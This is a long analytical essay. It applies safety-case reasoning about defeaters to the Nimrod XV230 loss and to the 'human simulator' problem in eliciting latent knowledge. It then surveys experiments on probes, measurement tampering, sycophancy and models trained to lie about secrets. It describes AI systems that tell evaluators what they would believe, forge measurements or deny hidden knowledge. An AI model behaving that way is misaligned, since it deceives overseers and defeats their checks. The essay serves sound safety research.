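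The project team then went through the outstanding hazards and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. He traced the failures to a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. On that assumption, preparing the safety case only meant documenting what everybody already knew.

### Once in a million flying hours

According to Army Technology, George Baber, who led the project team, later said that the team and BAE Systems had graded the possibility of an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". He thought they should have graded it higher, which would have led to further action.

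The safety case cited "in-service data" as the grounds for calling a fuel pipe leak improbable. The Military Aviation Authority explains that "improbable" meant one leak from a fuel coupling in a million flying hours. The actual in-service data showed about 30 such leaks a year across the fleet in 1988, and about one a fortnight among the operational aircraft by 2006. At one leak per million flying hours, a leak every fortnight (336 hours) would require about 3,000 Nimrods flying continuously.

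Maintainers knew about the leaks because they repaired them, but nobody asked for their help with the safety case. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the review's chapter on organisational causes, notes that managers did not monitor trends in leaks and had no analysis of past duct failures. Haddon-Cave thought that a duct failure on another Nimrod, XV227, should have been a "wake up call". The duct, which was connected to the air-conditioning unit, burst in November 2004, while the safety case was still being written.

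A leak did not necessarily cause a fire. Many couplings were presumably nowhere near a hot pipe, and the fleet had survived hundreds of leaks. But thirty years of service without such a fire would also have been weak evidence for giving the fire a low rating. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, that record on its own gave only about an even chance of another thirty years without one. Part of the record also predated the permanent refuelling equipment, which dated from about 1989. For a fire that started with an overflow from that equipment, the relevant history was about half as long.

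### The doubts as defeaters

Nobody working on the Nimrod used the language of defeaters, but most of the doubts in the review fit the categories fairly well:

| Reason for doubt | Kind of defeater | What people did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the dry bay could catch fire on the duct (H73) | Rebutting: attacks the claim that the aircraft is safe | Left it open, then classed it as tolerable |
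| Fuel could overflow during refuelling and run back into the bay | Rebutting | Never identified it as a hazard |
| Couplings leaked far more often than once in a million hours | Undermining: attacks the evidence for "improbable" | Did not check the rating against the leak records |
| The bay had no fire detection or suppression, the duct was hot throughout the flight, and its insulation had gaps | Undermining: attacks the premises about protection against fire | Stated the opposite in the safety case |
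| Thirty years of service might not show that a fire was unlikely | Undercutting: attacks the step from past to future | Assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" |
| The list of hazards might be incomplete | Undercutting: attacks the step from "we have dealt with the hazards" to "the aircraft is safe" | Did not review past incidents critically |

The false statements about fire protection are perhaps the most surprising errors, because inspecting one aircraft would have revealed most of them. The compilers relied on a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist in that part of the aircraft. They also wrote that crews used the duct only when starting the engines, which any Nimrod crew could have corrected. They assumed that insulation kept the surfaces of the hot pipes cool, although some sections had no insulation and other parts of it were in poor condition.

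The overflow was also foreseeable, because earlier incidents had shown that the valve could expel fuel during refuelling and that fuel on the outside of the fuselage could get back in through joints further aft. To identify the hazard, the compilers only had to connect those incidents with the position of the duct.

Whether a possible fire is a rebutting defeater depends on the wording of the claim. If the claim is "this aircraft cannot catch fire in the dry bay", any possible fire there refutes it. Engineers usually claim instead that an aircraft is acceptably safe, which is compatible with a fire that would happen once in a trillion hours. The word "improbable" therefore determined whether H73 counted against the claim.

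### Open hazards under Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 did not exist in 2004, but under its rules the claim that the Nimrod was safe would have been unsupported at the handover. Forty per cent of the hazards were still open, and each was an unresolved doubt. Nobody could have closed the case by signing it while those doubts remained.

The verdict is less clear after the project team classed H73 as tolerable. This closely resembles accepting a residual doubt, because someone considered the hazard, judged the risk and recorded the judgement. But Bloomfield and Rushby's threshold is for risk, and the worst consequence of H73 was the loss of the aircraft and everyone aboard, so the acceptance depended entirely on the likelihood.

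Suppose, for illustration, that the operational Nimrods flew 500 hours in a fortnight. One leak a fortnight is then one in 500 hours, or 2,000 times the rate in the safety case. If the same fraction of leaks leads to a fire, the risk of fire from leaks is also 2,000 times as high as the safety case implies. An engineer who followed the rule carefully, but took the rating from the safety case, would have accepted that higher risk.

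The rules would also have done little about the overflow, because nobody had recorded it as a doubt. The best chance of catching it was to check the side-claim that the list of hazards was complete, but the evidence for that claim would have been poor. Operators at RAF Kinloss, where Nimrods were based, did not know that the original safety case existed, and the only terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

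### What a breaker would have done

In a worst-case review, the breaker could have defeated the safety case with one counterexample. A Nimrod refuels in the air, a tank overflows, the fuel runs back into the dry bay, and the duct ignites it. This sequence is physically possible and requires no broken part. The builder could not have replied that couplings rarely leak or that the fleet had flown for thirty years, so the "improbable" rating would not have been a reason to stop looking for hazards.

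According to the Military Aviation Authority, Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases for arguing that an aircraft is safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe, which made them "self-fulfilling prophesies". A breaker's job is to look for a story of how something could fail, although the breaker would still have had to think of the story in the Nimrod's case.

Once the breaker has won, the obvious repair is to stop using the hot pipes in flight, which removes the source of ignition instead of making a fire less likely. The RAF seems to have done this. A post in *Nimrod Information*, a pilots' forum thread and so not a strong source, reports that crews had not used the air-conditioning unit or its supply pipe in the air since the day of the accident. The only hot pipes still in use were close to the engines, where there were fire extinguishers. This repair would defeat the breaker's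 story about the dry bay, but the breaker could then describe a leak near an engine on a day when the extinguisher fails. That is also possible, and some fatal story is possible for every aircraft. A regulator who strictly applied the breaker's standard would therefore have grounded all aircraft, including the repaired Nimrods.

The coroner who held the inquest into the deaths recommended grounding the Nimrod fleet until engineers had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave thought this recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of the British requirement to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", under which operators must weigh each further reduction in risk against its cost and difficulty. He had promised to issue an interim report at once if he found anything that affected the fleet's immediate airworthiness, and he never felt the need to. The coroner would have let the aircraft fly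 after the repairs, so he was not applying a worst-case standard. But the disagreement shows that even a well-documented fatal flaw does not settle whether the rest of a fleet should stop flying.

### A bad application or a bad rule

Haddon-Cave himself thought people did the work badly. He wrote that if they had drawn up the safety case "with proper skill, care and attention", they would have found and dealt with the fire risks, and XV230 would not have been lost. Plenty of evidence supports this view. The leak records and reports were available, and a look inside the bay would have shown that it had no fire suppression.

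The review also explains why capable people did such poor work. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave describes years of cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence, including a target to reduce the logistics organisation's output costs by 20 per cent in five years. Baber told him of a "lack of supervision" from above at times. In 1998, a review team had warned that the Nimrod fleet was trying to do too much with too few people, and officials dismissed their concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Like Simon when he responded to Herbert's report about the swans, the officials attacked the reliability of the source. Doing so gave them no reason to think that the fleet was in good shape.

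On a less forgiving reading, the rule itself has a weakness, because engineers use credibility ratings to decide where to look. A hazard rated "improbable" gets less attention than one rated "probable", so when a rating is too low, people are less likely to discover the mistake. Baber's remark that a higher grade would have led to further action fits this reading. The Military Aviation Authority similarly says that the imaginary fire suppression system could have discouraged people from thinking harder about fire. The people who assign the ratings also often share the assumption that the ratings are supposed to test.

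Past success can lead people to assume that a system is safe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports the review's point that anyone judging by past incidents alone would have thought the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform safe the day before each disaster.

The rating does not explain everything, because it concerned leaks from couplings, which Haddon-Cave considered only the second most likely source of the fuel. Nobody had rated the overflow. Still, an honest rating for leaks would probably have drawn attention to the duct, and switching off the duct in flight would have protected the aircraft from both sources.

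Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so readers could not see which mattered. Dropping likelihood altogether would make this worse, because engineers who could not call any hazard improbable would have an even longer list and less idea of where to start.

The first reading seems to explain most of what went wrong with the Nimrod, since the rating contradicted records that the RAF already had. But carelessness did so much damage because the rating needed so little support. A stricter version of the rule would treat "leaks are improbable" as a claim with its own evidence and defeaters. A maintainer with a list of recent leaks could then have attached an undermining defeater to it, and the acceptance of H73 would have lapsed until someone answered the defeater. Engineers would still have to make judgements of credibility, because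 they would have to decide when they had checked a rating enough.

### From safety cases to "Risk Cases" and back

Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry of Defence bring safety cases in-house, make them more focused and proportionate, and rename them "Risk Cases". He also wanted an independent authority for military airworthiness. The safety consultancy Risktec's article *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles for a Risk Case, which form the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

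The regulator now exists, but the new name did not catch on. The Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses the term "Air System Safety Cases", and a lecture announced by HAW Hamburg (2025), a German university, describes work on one for the RAF's new Chinook helicopter. The accident is now covered in training material. The manual devotes much of a chapter to the Nimrod, and the British nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, ONR's *Safety cases*, has an appendix on the same shortcomings. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) still warned against "paper safety" and listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of the old regime.

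It is harder to say how much practice has improved. The Military Aviation Authority reports that its audits found safety cases poorly defined and "consequently, poorly understood", and that many contained evidence but no argument connecting it to the claim. It also endorses a point from the safety researcher Tim Kelly, whose article on the traps of safety cases Haddon-Cave thought should be compulsory reading. Kelly argues that the system works only if somebody has the skill to challenge the claims and assumptions in a safety case, which was QinetiQ's job on the Nimrod, and that organisations often overlook this skill.

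## The human simulator as a defeater

Anyone who compared the Nimrod's safety case with the leak records would have found a false premise. An argument can also fail when everything it cites is true. The standard example in alignment research is the human simulator, a reporter that answers with whatever a human observer would believe. The builder's first proposal was meant to produce a direct translator, a reporter that answers from the model's latent knowledge. The breaker used the human simulator to defeat that proposal. Researchers still use both terms, for example in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train language models.

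### Training on easy questions

The builder's first proposal, which Christiano and colleagues call the baseline strategy, was to train the reporter only on cases that people can judge. Every wrong answer adds to the reporter's loss, a penalty score, and gradient descent lowers this loss by making many small changes to the numbers inside the reporter. Once the reporter answers these cases correctly, researchers use it on cases that people can't judge and hope that it is still honest.

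The hope has some basis, because the predictor has to work out what is going on in the vault before it can forecast the footage, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that understanding into human words. Christiano and colleagues also set aside some bad reporters that would fit the training data, such as one that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana". They expect ordinary techniques for keeping models simple to deal with such cases. The human simulator is a more serious problem because it follows one sensible rule throughout.

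### Two networks and two reporters

In the breaker's test case, the predictor uses a Bayes net. Some of its variables represent the first part of the video, the vault's actions and the second part of the video. Others represent anything in between, from the voltage on a wire to whether a robber is in the building. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, computes the probability of each combination of the other values, and reads off the second part of the video.

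The people who label the training data watch both parts of the video and look at the actions. They infer the rest with their own network, then answer the question using its relevant variables. Their variable for the diamond's location might have values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", whereas the predictor's variables represent what is at each point in space.

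The direct translator goes through those points until it finds the diamond, and then checks which of the human categories that position falls under. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It runs them through a copy of the human network and reports what a person would conclude. An invented set of cases shows where the two reporters differ when someone asks whether the diamond is in the room:

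| What happens | What the video shows | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in front of the camera | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A weak AI system removes it and puts up a photograph with visible edges | A photograph | No | No | No |
| A strong AI system removes it and forges the footage perfectly | A diamond | None, because people can't judge this case | No | Yes |

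Training uses only cases like the first three, on which both reporters are always right. They therefore have the same loss, and more cases of the same kind would not change that. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find. If anything, the human simulator has a slight advantage, because it arrives at its answers the same way the people who wrote the labels did.

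Christiano and colleagues also give a version precise enough to program. Its world is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor uses the rules to assign a probability to each possible history of the cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts with objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. Someone asks how likely one of these objects is to be at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the matching pattern of cells is there. The human simulator converts each history into counts, computes what a person would infer from them, and averages the results.

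### The proposal as an assurance argument

An engineer could write the baseline strategy as a short assurance argument:

- Claim: this reporter is honest, even when people cannot check its answers.
- Evidence: its answers matched the labels on 10,000 easy questions.
- Inference: a reporter that matches the labels on easy questions is honest on all questions.

The engineer must define "honest" before anyone can sign off the claim, but the breaker can work with a looser definition because a clear enough failure counts as dishonest on any reasonable one. When ARC, the Alignment Research Center, announced the report, one of its authors wrote in the comments that its definitions worked better for judging a counterexample than as formal definitions.

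In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define an honest answer as one that gives the most probable value according to the model's own picture of the world. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are 99 per cent accurate. When the linesmen mislead the referee, the decision is wrong but still honest. The claim about the reporter can therefore be true even if some answers are false, as long as the model itself had the facts wrong.

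Assurance 2.0 would instead split the argument into a claim about "something measured" and a claim about "something useful", and Bloomfield and Rushby ask engineers to justify the move from one to the other. They illustrate this with a problem that the US Army Air Force took to its statisticians during the Second World War. Aircraft were returning from battle with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, and the air force wanted to know where to add armour. The evidence came only from aircraft that had returned, so it showed where an aircraft could take damage and survive rather than where it most needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour where there were no holes.

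The reporter's test results have a similar flaw, because they come only from cases that people could judge. The researchers found that the reporter is right when a person can tell what is right, but the useful claim is that it is honest when a person can't tell. The first claim is true of the human simulator and the second is false, so the human simulator is a defeater for the inference from the first to the second.

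### How the kind of defeater depends on the claim

The human simulator is an undercutting defeater for the claim "this reporter is honest". It gives a reason to stop relying on the good training answers, since a dishonest reporter would have given them too, but no reason to think that this reporter is dishonest. Gradient descent may well have found the direct translator. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the claim therefore becomes unsupported rather than false.

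If the builder instead claims that the baseline strategy always yields an honest reporter, the human simulator is a rebutting defeater, because a single dishonest reporter makes that claim false.

If "always" covers every admissible scenario, a possible failure refutes the claim. If it covers only the reporters that companies will train over the next five years, a possible failure does not refute it, because those reporters might all turn out to be direct translators. The claim is then only unsupported again, and the defeater is again an undercutting one.

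| Claim | Effect of the human simulator | Kind of defeater |
|---|---|---|
| This reporter is honest | Removes the support that the training answers seemed to give | Undercutting |
| This strategy yields an honest reporter in every admissible scenario | Makes the claim false | Rebutting |
| At least 99 per cent of training runs yield an honest reporter | Leaves the claim open until someone knows how often simulators appear | Undercutting |
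| This reporter agrees with people wherever they can judge | None, because a human simulator does agree with them | Not a defeater |

If researchers looked inside a trained reporter and saw that it used only the video and the actions, they would have a rebutting defeater for "this reporter is honest", which the breaker's story alone does not give them.

Friedl and colleagues have proved a general version of the breaker's point. They consider training strategies that could produce any "robustly capable" agent, meaning one that does as well as possible on the training objective however conditions change. If the people or tools evaluating the answers never make a mistake during training but would make one in some other situation, such a strategy may produce an agent that says whatever the evaluator would believe. This is because an agent that answers honestly and one that gives the evaluator's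 answer behave identically during training, so the strategy could produce either.

The paper's title sounds stronger than its result. The theorem refutes the claim that such a strategy guarantees honesty, but it doesn't give the probability that any particular reporter is dishonest. It also doesn't cover strategies that favour one capable agent over another, for instance by looking at more than the agent's answers.

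The theorem strengthens the breaker's case in one respect. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, so there is no mismatch between two Bayes nets. The ambiguity remains even without unfamiliar physics or alien concepts. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A model trained on these labels could learn to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. These categories differ only for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

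### What a perfect score is worth

Calling the evidence "undercut" suggests that it is worth nothing, but it could be worth a little, or less than nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several ways to measure how strongly evidence supports a claim. One comes from the statistician I. J. Good, and goes back to his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing:

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

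C is the claim and E is the evidence. The top of the fraction is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom is its probability if the claim is false. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the claim is true. At 0 bits the evidence makes no difference, and a negative value means the evidence counts against the claim.

For the baseline strategy, C is "this reporter is honest" and E is "this reporter matched every label". Suppose the labels are all correct and an honest reporter always matches them. If half of all dishonest reporters also match them, the perfect score gives log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, of support for C. If all dishonest reporters match them, it gives log₂(1/1), or 0 bits. Now suppose some labels are wrong, so that an honest reporter matches the whole set with probability 0.2, while a human simulator always does.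 If human simulators are the only dishonest reporters considered, the perfect score gives log₂(0.2/1), or about −2.3 bits.

These figures are invented, but they show how the same score could affect someone who starts out undecided and someone who starts out 90 per cent sure that the reporter is honest:

| Assumption | Value of a perfect score | Confidence after starting at 50% | Confidence after starting at 90% |
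|---|---|---|---|
| Half of dishonest reporters fit | 1 bit | 67% | 95% |
| All dishonest reporters fit | 0 bits | 50% | 90% |
| Honest reporters fit with probability 0.2, simulators always | −2.3 bits | 17% | 64% |

In the second row, the optimist is still 90 per cent confident after a test that proved nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a claim can be very probable given the evidence simply because people already thought it was probable. The optimist may be right, perhaps because translation is the natural way for a model to answer. But that is a separate claim about how training works, and it needs its own evidence.

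Bloomfield and colleagues connect such measures to the three values a claim can have. Strongly positive evidence makes the useful claim true, evidence close to zero leaves it unsupported, and strongly negative evidence makes it false. They give no cut-offs, but 1 bit would presumably not be enough for a safety claim. The second row of the table expresses the undercut argument in numbers.

It is hard to say which row is closest to reality, because that depends on how common human simulators are among dishonest reporters. If only one in a hundred were a simulator and the rest were crude liars who failed the test, a perfect score would provide about 6.6 bits of support, which is substantial. But once the test had exposed the crude liars, the only dishonest reporters left would be simulators, and further easy questions would add 0 bits. Bloomfield and Rushby make the general point that after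 many successful tests another success is no surprise, so engineers should look for a different kind of evidence.

The figure of one in a hundred also seems generous. Gradient descent keeps changing a reporter until it matches the labels, so the final reporter should match them well whichever kind it is. New easy questions would be a somewhat better test because they would catch a reporter that had merely memorised the answers, but a human simulator would also pass.

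### Mistakes in the labels

A perfect score could count against honesty. Good published an example of the same effect, which Bloomfield and Rushby retell. Suppose people know that they live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no ravens of any other colour and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random and it is a black raven. This fits the claim that all ravens are black, but it is about ten times as likely in the second world, where the claim is false. By Good's measure, the observation provides about −3.3 bits of evidence for the claim.

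With the reporter, the effect comes from mistakes that the human simulator copies and the direct translator does not. Suppose there are 10,000 labels and people get one in every 6,200 wrong, each time because something looked real and wasn't. A direct translator disagrees with every wrong label, so it matches the whole set only if the set contains no mistakes. The probability of that is (1 − 1/6,200)^10,000, or about 0.2. If people made only one mistake in every 100,000 labels, the probability would be about 0.9, and a perfect score would lower the log-odds that the reporter is a direct translator rather than a human simulator by only 0.14 bits.

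A wrong label is an undermining defeater because it makes a premise of the argument false. Such a defeater usually only removes some support for the claim, but a wrong label does more harm because training rewards a reporter for agreeing with it, and so for being a human simulator.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. An honest agent then cannot get the best possible score, so that score would be conclusive evidence of dishonesty. Random slips, such as a tired labeller occasionally pressing the wrong key, are less harmful because no reporter can predict them, and training may still favour honest answers.

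Christiano and colleagues agree that any systematic error favours the human simulator, but treat it as the lesser problem and suggest several remedies. Researchers could penalise an answer only when it is clearly worse than some alternative. They could also train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and discard or recheck the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be tolerable. But this reasoning assumes that training would find the direct translator if the labels were perfect. The baseline strategy gives no reason to expect that, so removing every mistake would only bring the value of a perfect score back up to 0 bits.

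### Whether engineers could accept the human simulator

Suppose a developer has trained a reporter on perfect labels and wants to deploy it, recording the possibility that it is a human simulator as a residual doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets engineers accept some doubts that they can't eliminate, but not a suspicion that a step in the reasoning is wrong. The possibility of a human simulator could count as either an acceptable doubt or a suspicion of that kind.

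The argument for accepting this defeater is that the human simulator is an unlisted exception, like the third fault in the two-fault system. The inference works for direct translators but not for human simulators, so a developer could add the side-claim that the reporter is not a human simulator and attach the doubt to that claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, this would be a deductiveness doubt, which engineers may accept if the risk is small enough. The developer knows exactly what the missing case is and what it would do, and can limit the damage, for example by using the reporter only as a second opinion in a vault that guards inspect every day. The owner would then learn nothing from a human simulator beyond what a careful look at the video would show, and the simulator would do little harm as long as nobody relaxed the inspections because of it.

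However, a third fault is a departure from how the system normally works, whereas training may produce a human simulator even when it goes exactly as planned. On this view, the flaw is in the rule that good answers to easy questions show honesty on hard ones. Like the inference from safe parts to a safe aircraft, this rule leaves out something that matters, which is how the reporter arrives at its answers. If the doubt is about the rule itself, the developer has to investigate and eliminate it, however unlikely a human simulator seems.

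If the two-fault example is a guide, the decision depends on whether anyone can estimate how often the gap will matter. The designers of the two-fault system chose its parts and had reasons to expect few failures, but nobody chose how the reporter computes its answers. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it may be infeasible to find reasons for trusting a machine-learning system after it is built, because it lacks the kind of design that could supply them.

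A record of past service would not help much either. People can usually find out when a part fails, but they believe a human simulator's false answers. The owner would therefore see roughly the same ten years without a known false answer from either reporter, unless a theft was discovered in some other way. The risk would also be higher than the rarity of undetectable tampering suggests, because the SmartVault searches for plans that people will approve of. With a human simulator answering their questions, a plan that deceives them scores as well as one that protects the diamond. Deceptive plans could therefore be very rare among all possible plans and still be common among those the search selects.

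For now, the case against acceptance seems stronger. The developer can say what a human simulator would do but not how likely the reporter is to be one, and without that likelihood cannot calculate a risk to compare with a threshold. A guess would help only if it were very favourable. Barrett and colleagues found that a fragment of an AI safety case with only seven components needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall. The optimist in the second row of the table, at 90 per cent, would fall well short.

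New evidence could change this verdict even if the reporter stayed the same. If experiments showed how often training produces human simulators, or if researchers could tell the two reporters apart by looking inside the model, the developer could estimate the likelihood of a human simulator and treat it much like a third fault. The breaker would still reject the strategy, because one failure in a billion training runs is enough to refute the claim that the strategy always works.

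Both could accept the narrower claim that the reporter answers correctly wherever people can judge the answer. A human simulator does not defeat this claim, and such a reporter might save people some work. But the owner wanted a reporter to learn about tampering that nobody can see on the video, and the narrower claim does not cover those cases.

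## Experiments on whether models report what they know

Before accepting the human simulator as a residual doubt, an assurance reviewer would ask how credible it is. Some experiments bear on this, though they used language models, not a SmartVault. In most of them the reporter is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers train the probe on statements whose truth they know and test it on others. They usually score it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

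### Bob's answers and a stolen diamond

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, used 12 datasets to make 96 models that, by design, make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions in contexts they could trust, then tested the probes on hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt. The best method scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

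This result weakens one pessimistic view, that a probe trained on easy cases will follow the model's output. The right answer was still in the activations, and the probe mostly recovered it. But the researchers had deliberately introduced the error and had an answer key for the hard questions.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) used a setup closer to the SmartVault. In one of its four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program that initially contains a diamond. A protector's code and a robber's code then act on the vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one hard case, the robber takes the diamond, but all three checks pass because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector's code has already rigged the other two checks.

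A small language model learns to predict the measurements, and the researchers try to turn it into a detector of whether the diamond is there. They have 5,000 trusted examples, in which all the checks pass only when the diamond is present, and 20,000 untrusted examples, a tenth of which are fake successes. They may not use the true answers for the untrusted examples. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on this dataset, but none matched a detector trained on the true answers. One of the better techniques looked for signs of tampering in cases where the measurements disagreed, because unsuccessful tampering often leaves one check failing.

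Results on the other datasets were worse. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that had a profit target and sometimes forged the bank's website instead of earning the money. Probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank the forgeries above the real profits. In another, the detector had to judge whether a program was correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No technique did nearly as well as the detector trained on true answers, and the simple baselines did better than the elaborate methods.

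People can sometimes detect tampering without labels for the hard cases, and a reviewer should count that in the builder's favour. But the reviewer would still not know whether a new use resembles the diamond example or the bank example. In a post about the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers guessed that tampering is the most important and tractable class of problems in eliciting latent knowledge.

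### From easy questions to hard ones

The baseline strategy needs honesty on easy questions to carry over to hard ones. Researchers disagree about how well accuracy carries over in this way. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites studies in which training on easy data worked almost as well on hard tests as training on hard data, and others in which training on hard data worked better. Many of these studies only sorted questions into "easy" and "hard", so the paper grades difficulty more finely, using the responses of thousands of language models. But even the hardest questions on such a scale have known answers, and the SmartVault's owner needs help with questions without known answers.

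*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a training method that uses no human labels. It searches for a set of true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On three tasks, including checking solutions to maths problems, the method matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowdsourced human labels. It also beat training on human labels in tasks where the models were far better than people.

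That removes one cause of human simulators, the labellers' mistakes, but human simulators remain possible. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and "what people believe" may also be a fairly consistent set of labels.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether a feature other than truth could determine a model's answers in this way. They gave models pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most unsupervised elicitation methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when extra punctuation was added instead, and less than 2 when the tense was changed. When asked whether statements from a fact-checking website were correct, nearly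 every method gave answers that followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

Canavan and colleagues trained one of their easy-to-hard probes on a simple dataset about which number is larger, then tested it on separating malicious computer commands from safe ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but on one with 8 billion the AUROC was only 0.67. No technique was reliable overall. The result with the agreeing character makes the human simulator more credible, because a person's opinion pulled the methods away from the truth. They also warn that such a failure could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the labels that exposed it.

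*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to correct the problem by telling the model how good its evaluator is. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right, and the reward partly depended on agreeing with the user. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. The evaluator was always somewhat suggestible in training, but the test prompts described one that was not suggestible at all. The model endorsed 21.6 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 per cent after training without the descriptions.

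The training runs behind that average varied widely. Six of the nine learned to follow the description, and three stayed about as sycophantic as before. Reviewers want failure rates like this because they measure how often training goes wrong, rather than only showing that it can. But this one comes from nine runs on sums that anybody can check.

### The true answer or the expected one

EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection contest, reports that all five linear probes tested gave significantly inverted signals, doing worse than guessing, on at least one unfamiliar dataset. This might suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth or that the probe had failed.

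*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an explanation much like the breaker's. Researchers often fit a probe on contexts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer and the answer the task calls for are always the same there, so the data fit a truth probe and an "expected answer" probe equally well. When the task calls for a lie, the two answers are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the expected answer add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.37 for truth therefore scores 0.63 for the expected answer.

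In one test, two probes were perfect on new truthful examples, but on trials where truth and expectation differed, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. This is evidence that a reporter can have a perfect training record whether it tracks the truth or the expectation, which the breaker had argued only from a story about Bayes nets. It also suggests an easy precaution, which is to include cases where the two differ. Researchers can do that for a lie they have requested, but not for tampering that no human can recognise.

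### Planted lies

Models sometimes say things that contradict what they know, and greater ability doesn't seem to prevent this. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. But researchers need examples they can confidently label as lies to test a lie detector, so they often create them deliberately.

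Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then scored each elicitation method by whether it helped an auditor model guess the secret. The best methods supplied the first few words of a reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to the model's internals.

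It is unclear whether such a model believes its secret. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare some planted lies to the whining of a dog that wants to play in the garden. The owner thinks the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, with no view about what Alice will believe. Prompting a model to lie has its own problems, since the model may treat the request as roleplay, or the prompt may change what the model believes.

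If a model's response is a reflex, a detector that doesn't flag it may not have made an error, and a detector that does may have detected only the reflex. The doubtful label makes the test less reliable in both cases.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, dealt with this by checking beliefs before testing detectors. They trained 13 model organisms, which are models made to misbehave in a known way for study. Each reasoned about its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought (the working it writes before answering), then denied that behaviour in its answer. The researchers also looked for the belief in unrelated tasks. They asked the models with a secret about the user's gender to translate sentences like "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's form depends on the speaker's gender. The better of the two base models produced organisms that acted on the secret in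 78 per cent of such cases.

They then compared detectors on lies they had requested in a prompt and lies they had trained in. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.50:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
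| Classifier using yes-or-no replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Across 31 models, the detectors were better at catching prompted lies when the model was more capable. A reviewer who saw only that result would have been too optimistic. A judge model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only model organisms whose chain of thought revealed the belief, which favoured this judge. The second probe did well when the researchers used prompting to give the model the same secret about gender, so fine-tuning seems to have caused the probe's decline.

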